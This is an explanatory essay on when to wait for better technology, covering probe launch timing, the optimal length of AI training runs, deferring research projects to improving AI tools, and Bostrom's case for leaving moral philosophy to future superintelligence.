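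Kennedy also believes that growth survives almost anything. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) summarises his evidence. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, and the population did not recover until about 1600. Yet within roughly 150 years of the plague, Europeans had reached America, improved their ships and developed credit banking. Paul Gilster, the blog's writer and a medievalist by training, found this optimism hard to accept. Even if Kennedy is right, a 150-year setback would delay a ship by about the length of its voyage.

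The argument is plausible for the world economy, but a ship's speed depends on a few technologies, and these have improved in bursts. By Heller's figures, aircraft went from 11 km/h in 1903 to about 1,000 km/h in the 1940s, doubling in speed every six years or so. i4is, an organisation that studies interstellar flight, gives speeds of about 17 km/s for the two Voyagers, launched in 1977, and about 18 km/s for New Horizons, launched in 2006. At that rate, speed doubles in around 350 years. The long-run average includes both the breakthroughs and the long flat stretches between them, so a crew planning to leave within the next few decades may never see progress close to the average rate.

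World energy production has grown much more slowly than the energy per kilogram of spacecraft would have to grow to sustain Heller's trend. Millis found that world production grew by 1.89% a year from 1980 to 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. Heller's speed growth requires the energy per kilogram to rise by 9.7% a year, about five times as fast. Going from Voyager's speed to 20% of light speed takes about 12 million times as much energy per kilogram. If a probe's weight and its share of the world's energy stayed fixed, growth at 1.89% a year would take about 870 years to provide that increase. To keep to Heller's schedule, engineers would have to make probes much lighter, as Starshot intended, or governments would have to devote a much larger share of the world's energy to them.

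Heller does not claim that the historical trend will continue, and he warns that small changes in the growth rate dramatically affect the results. He estimates that doubling or halving the speed at either end of his record would change the doubling time by only about a year. Readers of Centauri Dreams proposed bigger changes. One proposal was to start with a galloping horse, which reaches 45 mph for short distances, about 20 times the speed of Trevithick's locomotive. This raises the doubling time to 22 years. Others objected that Voyager 1 belongs in 1977, when it was launched. With that change, speed doubles every 12 years up to 1977, faster than Heller's estimate, and barely grows afterwards.

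For a probe to Alpha Centauri that starts from Voyager's speed, and without the small correction for relativity, the choice of growth rate gives these dates:

| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time of speed | Wait | Voyage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heller's record | 15 years | 177 | 22 | 198 |
| The same record, starting with a horse | 22 years | 244 | 31 | 275 |
| World energy production | 74 years | 701 | 107 | 808 |
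| Kennedy's assumption | 100 years | 904 | 144 | 1,048 |

All four agree that nobody should launch now. At Voyager's speed the trip takes about 76,000 years, so waiting another year means arriving sooner if speeds rise by more than about one part in 76,000 that year. Their recommended launch dates differ by more than seven centuries.

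## Do AI developers time their training runs this way?

In a training run, a developer feeds data through an AI model on many chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that runs of large models will probably last less than 14 or 15 months, because a run that started later with better chips and methods would outperform a longer one. Few known runs have come close to that length, but there is little evidence that developers chose their run lengths for this reason.

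### The best run for a fixed deadline

Suppose a model must be ready at time T. The developer has a fixed sum for chips and spends all of it at the start of the run, time S. If H(S) is the computing that a dollar's worth of chips does per year when bought at time S, then by the deadline:

computing per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. If H grows at rate g, differentiating with respect to S and setting the result to zero gives:

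H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0

T − S = 1/g

The run should therefore last one critical time, which is about 3.6 years, or 43 months, if only chips improve.

Training methods improve too. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition fell 44-fold in seven years, which is a growth rate of 0.541 a year. The computing that went into large training runs was growing at about 1.31 a year, much faster than chips were improving, and they put the remaining 1.03 down to bigger budgets. These gains multiply, so their growth rates add:

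| What improves while the developer waits | Growth rate per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

(The article's introduction still puts the last of these at under three months, which doesn't match its own growth rates.)

A developer with a growing budget could also start now and add chips as the money comes in. It then has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, so the limit for chips and budgets returns from 9.1 months to 3.6 years. Better algorithms are harder to add, because the developer largely settles the training method at the start. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues extended their article to cover a developer who can add chips but not change the method, and found a limit of 10.2 months.

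The 10.2-month run is shorter than the 1.2 years for chips and algorithms with a fixed budget because about 40% of its computing comes from chips bought after the start, which have to use the original method. A later start would give those chips a better method without reducing their running time.

### The 2025 update

Epoch AI revised the limit in 2025, based on algorithms improving 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improving 1.35x a year. The natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35 are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to a g of 1.40 a year, so the best run lasts 8.6 months. The 90% confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

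Nearly four fifths of that growth comes from algorithms, and their estimate is also the less certain of the two, ranging from 2x to 6x a year. If chips stay at 1.35x, the limit is 12.1 months at the slow end of that range and 5.7 months at the fast end. With algorithms at 2x and chips also at the bottom of their range, the limit is 13.1 months, which is below the published upper end of 14.2. Rounding may explain the difference. Changing the estimate for chips has much less effect. The more recent figure of 49% a year for AI chips lowers the limit only to 8.0 months.

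Epoch AI left growing budgets out of this update because a developer can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort. But by the formula of May 2026, budgets still affect the limit when the method is fixed. Combining the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms with the 2022 rate for budgets gives a limit of about 6.6 months. This figure is calculated from the published formula and is not an Epoch AI estimate, and budgets may no longer be growing as fast as they were in 2022.

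### How long do real runs last?

To estimate when developers might reach the limit, Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five that had used the most training compute when it came out. Their training time grew by about 1.4x a year. If that continues, runs will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth would then slow unless developers used more chips instead.

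The individual runs that Epoch AI lists, up to July 2025, point to a later date. These are some of the largest:

| Model | Published | Days of training | Computing (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 1 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 161 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 89 | 123 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 1,130 |

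Run length rose sixfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and then stayed at around three months. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computing as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so all of the increase came from more or better chips. If run length grows by 1.4x a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it reaches 8.6 months in spring 2028, about a year later than Epoch AI's central estimate. Six models are a weak basis for a forecast, but they suggest that much of the measured growth happened before 2023.

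At 2025 growth rates and with the same deadline, a developer who trains for 90 days instead of 8.6 months still gets about two thirds as much out of each dollar.

### A test on 95 runs

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post from a spring 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI researchers and Harvard students, compares Epoch AI's model with records of past training runs. It starts with 746 runs, but most have no recorded length, and only 95 have the information needed for most of the comparisons. The work was motivated partly by regulation, since inspectors who visit data centres only periodically could miss a short run.

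The longest of these runs lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. An updated estimate of algorithmic progress had changed the four limits in the table of growth rates to 42.6, 10.0, 9.1 and 5.4 months, so only the 5.4-month limit was clearly wrong.

That six-month run was almost certainly OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports 180 days of training spread over ten months, because the team sometimes had to restart or go back to an earlier version. Epoch AI's later list counts the whole period, 296 days or 9.7 months. By that count, the run exceeded the 9.1-month limit too. The choice of count matters because chips and methods keep improving while a run is idle.

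The post also looks for signs that developers were trading run length against better chips, and finds none. Chips were on average 2.54 years old when a run used them, and gave about half as much computing per dollar as the best chips available. If developers were making the trade-off in the model, runs on better chips should have been shorter, at least among runs from the same year. That pattern appeared only in 2016, a year with four runs. The runs that used the most computing didn't fit the model any better, since their chips were three years old on average.

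Some AI developers still train on old chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the main part of the model's training took about 23 days on up to 512 Nvidia A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020.

The trade-off is missing partly because new chips arrive every year or two, while most runs take weeks or months. A developer who delays a run by a month will usually end up with the same chips. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they couldn't plan around progress in chips and algorithms because it was too hard to predict. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through, though this claim is second-hand.

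The post is less convincing in how it uses the fact that longer runs got more computing per dollar. It reasonably takes this as a sign that developers were not maximising computing per dollar. But almost all the runs were far shorter than the limits, and the model also implies that such runs would have done better if they had been longer. The finding is therefore evidence against the model as a description of what developers do, but it does not change the limits.

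The post reaches a similar conclusion, with more than 95% confidence that the model does not describe how developers have chosen run lengths and 85% confidence that this will stay true. It still describes the limits as plausible, and its rough extrapolation puts the longest runs at 6.6 months in 2030.

### Is it at least an upper limit?

In a reply to the post, an Epoch AI researcher said the argument still gives a compelling upper bound of roughly a year on the length of a training run. Pressure to release a model early makes runs shorter still, which is consistent with that bound. Sevilla and colleagues give further reasons to expect shorter runs. Developers who are unsure about future progress will not want to commit money for long, and big clusters keep breaking down. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 linked machines, the team could not keep the run going for more than a day or two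 at a time.

This defence is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test, because a three-month run fits a limit of 8.6 months whatever the developer's reasons for choosing that length.

The limit also depends on the assumption that developers cannot change their methods during a run. OpenAI Five is a partial counterexample. Its developers changed the training process, the network and the parts of the game it supported more than twenty times, using techniques they called "surgery" to convert the old network into a new one that played equally well. Eight days before the match against the champions, they moved the system to a new version of the game. They estimated that retraining from scratch after every major change would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though in practice they would have made fewer changes.

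Surgery had a drawback. After the match, the team trained a new system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final methods. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the original. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the original, which had levelled off at a lower level of skill. The later, shorter run therefore produced the more skilled system, as Sevilla and colleagues' argument implies it should.

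But Rerun was possible only because of the original run. The final code and methods came from lessons learned during the ten months, as Berner and colleagues point out, so the team could not have gotten them by waiting. It is fairly safe to assume that chips will improve whether or not a particular lab trains a model this year. That assumption is much less safe for algorithms, which make up most of the growth in the 2025 estimate.

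### Renting chips and using more of them

The fixed-deadline rule treats chips as something a developer buys for one run and has no use for otherwise. A developer who rents pays by the hour, so 1,000 chips for 100 days cost the same as 10,000 chips for ten days. If the work divides perfectly between chips, the length of the run drops out of the calculation:

computing = H(S) × money spent

Here H(S) is the amount of computing that a dollar of rent buys at time S. The best plan in this case is to wait until just before the deadline, then train very briefly on an enormous number of chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not apply to a developer who rents a small part of the available capacity.

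A lab that owns its chips can postpone a final training run without leaving them idle, because they have other uses before and after the run. This makes owning chips less different from renting them than it sounds. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the run that produces a released model as the last step in a long process. Companies also use their chips for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for models they never release.

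Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways, and both gave about $490 million. The first used a price per chip-hour. The second added the cost of power to the value the chips lost during the run. Both estimates are rough, so such close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that treating owned chips as rented is a fair approximation.

Developers can't rent unlimited chips, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of the year, and that a training run about three times the size of Grok 3's would need at least 200,000. Finishing that run in a tenth of the time would take at least two million. Developers also can't get that many chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between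 deciding to build and having the chips. The biggest developers must therefore commit to chips long before they use them, even if they decide on the training run much later.

Adding machines also speeds up training less than proportionally. In small experiments on the early part of training, Berner and colleagues found that eight times as many machines reached a given level of skill only about 2.5 times as fast. On that basis, they thought Rerun might have taken five months instead of two with an eighth of the machines. If so, the two-month run used 3.2 times as much computing as the five-month run would have. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's 2025 update, starting three months later makes each dollar go only about 1.4 times as far, so waiting and then hurrying would cost more than starting earlier with fewer machines.

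The same comparison works for any run. At those rates, starting a month later makes each dollar go about 12% further. A developer who rents machines should therefore keep shortening the run until cutting another month would increase the computing it needs by more than about 12%. That point depends on the model and the stage of training. Berner and colleagues suspected that extra machines would help more later in training, as the problem became harder.

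## When should a researcher leave a project to better AI tools?

Researchers usually have more ideas than time. Many want to get the most out of their working months rather than finish one particular job as early as possible, and the two aims can lead to opposite answers. Suppose AI tools halve coding time every year. If a researcher waits two years to start a coding job that would take 12 months today, it will take her only three. She will finish in month 27 instead of month 12, but she will have nine more months for other work.

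A LessWrong post from the start of 2025 recommends postponing engineering-heavy research that isn't urgent. It suggests assuming that coding time halves each year, so a project postponed for two years would need only a quarter of the engineering time.

He tried the idea on five papers he had helped to write in 2024, and thought three of them well timed. One exposed a way to steal part of a commercial language model, and a security flaw is worth reporting at once. Another was a long survey that other researchers use as a reference, and the third popularised a method that other groups soon built on. He would have handled the remaining two differently. Most of the work on a dataset from a hacking competition went into building the platform, and the models that the contestants attacked were soon out of date. A 56-page paper on testing AI forecasters will be of limited use until the forecasters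 improve, so a quick 15-page version might have been enough. (He concludes that half of the papers were mistimed, but his own verdicts make it two of five.)

Mollick had looked back on his own work in the same way a year earlier, in his One Useful Thing essay. He and the game designer Justin Gary had built a board game that led teams through the steps of inventing something, and teams often came up with a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. The two were discussing an improved version when GPT-4 appeared. Mollick then wrote a prompt that took the AI through similar steps and returned a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes, which meant he might not need the second game at all. He could not have learned this from a growth rate for the speed of game design. His checklist for new projects therefore includes the question of whether AI will change what the project is for, which the wait calculation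 leaves out.

### Results that nobody needs yet

Campolo (2020), in *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from July of that year, gives a condition for waiting that involves no growth rate. A project can wait if:

date the tool arrives + time the project takes with the tool < date somebody uses the result

Campolo's example is an imaginary Project Uranus, which would work out how best to exploit the planet's natural resources and would take five years with current methods. Suppose a research tool arrives in ten years and cuts the work to one year, and nobody can reach Uranus for 40 years. Waiting for the tool means the project ends in year 11 instead of year 5. That would be far too long to wait if the aim were to finish early, but the delay leaves nobody worse off because nobody can use the results before year 40. Delay seems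 harmless for a good deal of philosophy too.

Both dates are easy to get wrong. The tool's arrival date should be the day the researcher can use it well, which may be long after its release. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, a note on planning AI safety research, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who imagines one year with AI that speeds up work threefold and another with AI that speeds it up tenfold. He thinks safety researchers might lose half the benefit to integration delays and other difficulties. The note recommends setting up the software and habits for automated research now, even if the research itself can wait.

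The date of use tends to be earlier than it looks. The LessWrong post points out that new research agendas and policy arguments work by spreading from person to person, which takes time. If a government will decide something in year 5, an argument published that year is probably too late. A result can also matter before anyone applies it. If Project Uranus found nothing worth extracting, the ships' engineers would want to know before they started designing.

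A delay does no harm when Campolo's condition is met, but the researcher still needs something better to do in the meantime. *Should we just wait* suggests writing a detailed proposal for the big project, then working on smaller ones. It roughly estimates that a team could complete ten small projects in six months and then the big one in two, compared with seven months for the big one alone. The team would finish the big project a month later but would also have results from ten others.

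### When only part of the work gets faster

Few research projects consist entirely of coding. Call the length of the whole project N, and let p be the share of it that better tools speed up. If the researcher postpones everything by s months and then uses the tools of that day, she finishes at:

finish time = s + (1 − p)N + pN·e^(−gs)

The first month of waiting saves about g × pN months of work, so it makes her finish sooner only if pN, the part of the project that gets faster, is longer than the critical time, 1/g. She should leave the rest of the project out of this comparison.

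Suppose a 24-month project is half thinking and half coding, and coding time halves every year. The project should start today, because its 12 months of coding are below the critical time of 17.3 months. A planner who treated all 24 months as coding would wrongly wait almost six months before starting.

The order of the work matters more than the start date. If the researcher codes first, she finishes in month 24. If she thinks first, the tools are twice as fast when she begins coding in month 12, so coding takes six months instead of 12 and she finishes in month 18. If she waited six months to start and then did the thinking first, she would finish in month 22.

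These are the results for 24-month projects with different amounts of coding, when the thinking comes first:

| Share of coding | Months of thinking | Months of coding | Finish (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18 | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| 50% | 12 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 6 | 12.7 | 18.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

In the third row, the coding part takes 18 months, slightly longer than the critical time. The researcher still shouldn't wait, because tools will improve during the six months of thinking and reduce the coding to 12.7 months. Only the all-coding project would finish sooner if the researcher waited idly, and then by just one month.

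Research rarely divides into a thinking half and a coding half, because results from the code change what the researcher thinks. Suppose she works in four rounds, each with three months of thinking followed by coding that would take three months with today's tools. If she adopts the newest tools at the start of each round of coding, she finishes in month 18.8, less than a month later than if she had done all the thinking first.

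Longer projects with more coding seem to justify a wait. A four-year project that is nine tenths coding would finish in month 33 if the researcher did the thinking, waited 11 months and then coded, and in month 37 or 38 if she didn't wait. But this assumes she codes with the same tools until she finishes. People generally rent AI coding tools, and code written with one model carries over to the next. If she starts coding straight after the thinking and always uses the newest tools, she finishes in month 23. A researcher who wants the earliest finish therefore has little reason to wait for gradual improvements, and the main reason to defer is to save her own time.

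The calculations so far assume that the thinking never gets faster. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute has tentatively estimated that well-defined mathematical work may be automated about 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. He made the estimate when the best models solved about half the problems in the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, so it may already be out of date. Even if the lag is only six months, thinking first is still better in the 24-month example. It finishes the project in month 18, while coding first and leaving the thinking until month 12 would finish it in month 20 or 21.

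### When the arrival date is uncertain

Campolo admits that in practice nobody knows the dates in his condition. Suppose a tool that reduces a job to six months arrives at random, at a rate of 0.5 a year, and somebody needs the result in five years. The average wait is two years, so a planner who uses the average expects to finish after 2.5 years, halfway to the deadline.

However, the tool has to arrive by year 4.5, and the chance that it doesn't is e^(−0.5 × 4.5), or 10.5%. If the job would take two years with today's tools, waiting saves the researcher about a year and a half of work on average but reduces the result's expected value by about a tenth. She should wait only if the result is worth less to her than about 15 years of her own work.

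She can do better by setting a date to stop waiting. The job takes two years without the tool, so she can wait until year 3, start with whatever is available, and be certain to deliver on time. The tool has a 78% chance of arriving before year 3, and on average she spends ten months on the job instead of two years. A five-year job with a five-year deadline leaves no time to wait, so she would have to start today or risk missing the deadline.

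The rate is also a guess. If the researcher thinks that 0.5 a year and 0.1 a year are equally likely, the chance of missing the deadline by waiting rises from 10.5% to 37%. Three years without the tool wouldn't change its chance of arriving in the fourth if she knew the rate, but because she doesn't, they are evidence for the slower rate, whose probability rises from 50% to 77%. She should therefore become less willing to wait as time passes, even though she may feel that the tool must be due.

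### The value of being able to say no

Waiting can also be worthwhile because the researcher can learn more about a project's value before she commits. Suppose a study of a safety flaw in today's AI models takes ten months. If next year's models have the same flaw, she values the study at 18 months of her work. Otherwise, she values it at 6 months. The two cases are equally likely, so the study is worth 12 months on average, and starting now gains her an average of two months.

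If she waits a year and then does the study only if the flaw is still there, she has an even chance of gaining eight months and otherwise loses nothing, so waiting is worth four months on average. Starting now is better than never doing the study, but worse than waiting. Economists call the difference in value between waiting and starting now an option value, because waiting keeps open the option of not investing. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. An irreversible investment should have to do better than break even, because making it gives up the option to wait.

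Delay usually makes a study less valuable. If the study loses a quarter of its value over the year, waiting is worth only 1.75 months, and the researcher should start now.

Often the researcher is unsure whether the method will work, and she would be just as unsure after waiting a year. But suppose the first month of the study shows whether it works. If she stops when it doesn't, the study is worth 3.5 months on average. A short trial therefore gets her most of the benefit that waiting would bring if the answer arrived by itself.

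Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, builds a model of this choice for companies that are adopting AI. A company can install a full system now, run a pilot, or wait. A full system earns money immediately, but captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot earns nothing, but builds up skills that make a later system more valuable, and the company can still walk away. The model includes this case, in which AI will on average be 80% better in the second period:

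| Share of later improvement that today's system captures | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

Installing now becomes the best choice, by Tewari's formula, once the system captures about 48% of the improvement. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and piloting more valuable, because the company can abandon its plans if AI improves less than expected. Faster expected progress can make installing now less attractive, even though AI has become more useful.

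The figures are illustrative, and Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI. The model is also about companies, so applying it to research takes some care. But researchers can influence the share of later improvement that a system captures, which is a partial form of carry-over. A project whose code any new model can read and extend is closer to the second row than the first. Tewari also finds that a pilot is better than waiting only if the expected value of what people learn from it exceeds its cost. A polished demonstration built around one model's quirks may teach them very little they can use with the next model.

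### How fast are the tools improving?

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people take. METR (2026) reports that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months to January. If agents' speed had grown at that rate, the critical time would be five months, and researchers should postpone any project longer than that whose work cannot carry over.

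However, a time horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, not how fast it completes them. If the horizon grows from one hour to six, the agent may succeed more often at a half-hour task it could already do, but the task takes just as long as before. Tasks that would take a person a month remain out of reach. The researcher saves most when the horizon passes the length of the tasks in her own project, which is more like the arrival of a tool in Campolo's condition than steady growth. Even then, about half the attempts at tasks near the horizon fail, and she has to find out which ones.

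*METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its human completion times probably overstate how long experts would need. The people who did the tasks knew much less about them than professionals know about similar work in their jobs. A researcher who has spent years with her own code might need one hour for a task that METR would count as several hours.

METR has also tried to measure speed directly. In a trial with data from February to June 2025, it randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers would do each task with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less.

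The new intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the others, so both include no effect. METR also warns that the sample had become biased. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The sample therefore lacked the tasks that AI would speed up most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. The trials suggest that the tools improved a good deal during 2025, but they aren't reliable enough to calculate a growth rate from.

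Surveys give numbers that fit the formulas better but are no more reliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI let them work three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

Growth from 1.3 to 2 in a year implies a critical time of 28 months, and growth from 2 to 2.5 implies 54 months. By the respondents' forecast, a project would have to take more than four and a half years for an idle wait to finish it sooner. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged their own speed in the past.

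The gap between speed and value has several causes. One is that people choose which tasks to give to AI. METR (2026) used records from seven of its technical staff to estimate that they finished work with Claude Code, a coding agent, 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the staff's real gains, since people may use AI on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

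Another cause is that code is only one ingredient of research. METR (2026) examined what an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce would mean for their research. Coding could have become enormously faster while extra code is worth little, because other steps hold the research back, or coding could have become only moderately faster while extra code is worth a lot. If other steps hold the research back strongly, coding must have sped up at least 23-fold. A researcher cannot tell from the amount of code alone which explanation is right, or how much sooner a project would finish.

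A 23-fold speedup in coding shortens the 24-month project only to 12.5 months, because it cuts the 12 months of coding to about two weeks but doesn't shorten the 12 months of thinking. Further improvements in coding tools could save at most those two weeks. The share p falls as the tools improve, so there is less reason to wait for them, unless they start to speed up the thinking.

All the AI researchers in a set of older Epoch AI interviews expected engineering to be the main part of their work that AI would automate over the following five years. Their descriptions suggested that planning and forming hypotheses, though vital, take relatively little of a project's time. If so, p was high then, and researchers had more to gain from waiting than in the half-and-half example. Those who already leave most of their coding to AI have less to gain.

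### Leaving the whole project to an agent

To hand over an entire project, a researcher needs an agent that can also do the thinking. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this on two research questions from papers that only the research teams had seen. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

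The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They hit only one problem they couldn't fix themselves, a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 colleagues who predicted how this part would go had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The papers were still poor, and the original authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Africa, who graded one, called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors', but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and used less than half of their model-use budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found,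 but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

A researcher has no reason to delay a project over engineering that agents already do well, because she can hand it to them today. But the human part of the work doesn't end when she has chosen a hypothesis, because the agents went wrong later, when they had to decide whether a failed test had disproved an idea or was too weak to show anything. She would need to come back to the project each time such a decision came up, as in the example with four rounds.

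The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, and a researcher deciding whether to wait should look for those results. The two rejected papers show what agents could not do in the summer of 2026, but not how fast their research judgement is improving. A researcher who postpones a whole project is betting on a jump in ability whose date nobody knows, and so needs to set a date to stop waiting.

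AI tools are more likely to succeed when a computer program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. A project to improve a known score is therefore a much better candidate for deferral than one in which somebody has to decide what would count as an answer.

### Skills and rivals

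The LessWrong author admits that a key product of research is the researcher's own expertise, and that he became a better researcher in the year he audited. Counting only the papers therefore undervalues early work. Mollick proposes treating a project that AI may soon overtake as a way of learning, and running it more experimentally than one meant to produce a finished product.

Some of these skills, such as writing a certain kind of code, may lose much of their value when an agent can do the work. But the ability to tell a good result from a bad one becomes more valuable when agents produce more of both. The original authors in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could judge the agents' papers in detail because they had spent months on the same questions. A researcher who had left the question to an agent from the start would have had more trouble seeing that the agent's experiments were too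 weak.

Waiting also gives other people time to do the project first. The LessWrong author reports that another group independently did much of the work on stealing part of a language model and published it a week after his team. If his team had waited for better tools, it would have lost the credit, but the world would have had most of the result almost as soon. A commenter on Campolo's post argues that when a future tool makes a project easier, other people become more likely to do it before anyone needs the result. A researcher who does it early may therefore add less than she thinks.

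Whether a researcher should wait depends on what she wants. In Tewari's model, competition reduces the value of waiting, because a company that enters late may lose customers. A researcher who wants credit for a discovery should likewise start earlier than the formulas suggest, because a rival may publish first. One who only wants the question answered loses nothing if a rival answers it first, but she does lose if every rival is also waiting, as in the incentive trap. She can reduce that risk by publishing her proposal, so that anyone with the tools and time can take it up.

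## What is the case for leaving moral questions to future AI?

Under Campolo's condition, a project can wait if a better tool will finish it before anyone uses the result. Much of moral philosophy seems to meet that condition easily. For example, people have argued for more than two thousand years about whether pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and nobody has set a deadline for an answer.

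The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for leaving such questions to abler minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He starts from a colleague's joke that winning the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, proves you could have done something important but did something else. Somebody would usually have proved the theorem later anyway, so the discovery is worth only as much as having the answer sooner. That can be a lot if people act on the answer at once, or if urgent work builds on it. Otherwise it may be almost nothing, however hard the problem was.

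Bostrom expects a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, to answer the basic questions of philosophy better than today's philosophers can. He therefore proposes "deferred gratification", in which philosophers leave some of the eternal questions for a while and work to make it more likely that they will have competent successors. *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, describes this as choosing time-sensitive problems over timeless ones.

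An example with invented numbers shows how the trade could be worthwhile. Suppose philosophy has 100 open questions, and each answer is worth one point for every year people have it. A philosopher who answers one question ten years before an AI would have done so gains ten points. If competent successors arrive, people will have all 100 answers for, say, a thousand years, which is worth 100,000 points. She would do as much good by raising the chance of that outcome by one in 10,000. That is a large effect for one person, but if she counts a million years instead of a thousand, one in ten million is enough.

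Bostrom suggests that some of the best minds might want to switch from philosophy to problems where an earlier answer makes a difference. He doesn't want everyone to stop doing philosophy, which can be worth doing because it educates or delights people.

Elsewhere in the book he gives another reason for caution about present answers. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even someone who rightly believed that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad would still have to answer at least eight more questions, such as whether the two cancel out and whether an exact copy of a happy brain doubles the happiness. With an 80% chance of being right on each of eight independent questions, she would have a 17% chance of getting them all right. This is a good reason not to build today's moral views permanently into a powerful AI, but a weaker reason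 to stop working on them, since better views would be less dangerous.

### Four premises

Bostrom's reasoning justifies deferral, or deliberately leaving a question for better-equipped people or machines, only if four premises are true. Three of them correspond to assumptions of the wait calculation:

| Premise | Assumption of the wait calculation |
|---|---|
| Future AI will do moral philosophy much faster or better than people do | The tools improve at a known rate, whether or not this job starts |
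| People will be able to use its answers | The result is equally good whoever produces it |
| Little that depends on the answers must be decided before then | Finishing later does no harm beyond the delay |
| Present effort has better uses | None, since a waiting team may sit idle |

The wait calculation also assumes that the planner knows how much work there is and that work can't be moved to new tools. The case for deferral doesn't depend on either assumption. Nobody knows how much work a moral question takes, but the larger the job, the more time a faster worker saves. Philosophical work carries over well, because anyone can read an old argument and continue from it. As with computers, though, early work saves little time if the successor is very fast. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, ten years of human work beforehand bring the answer forward by about five weeks.

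One member of the reading group doubted that much more AI safety research would help while human-level AI still seemed far away, because the useful projects might soon run out. Another disagreed with Bostrom completely, arguing that the hardest problems in his book are about what we should value and that philosophy has fallen behind, so an ideal planner would slow down science until philosophy caught up. Both objections have some force, though the first was stronger in 2015, when the group met, than it is now. The second is right about any question that the designers of a powerful AI must answer before they build it.

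If people can neither check a moral answer nor understand the reasons for it, they may also be unable to use it as they would a computed number.

### What should come early and what should come late?

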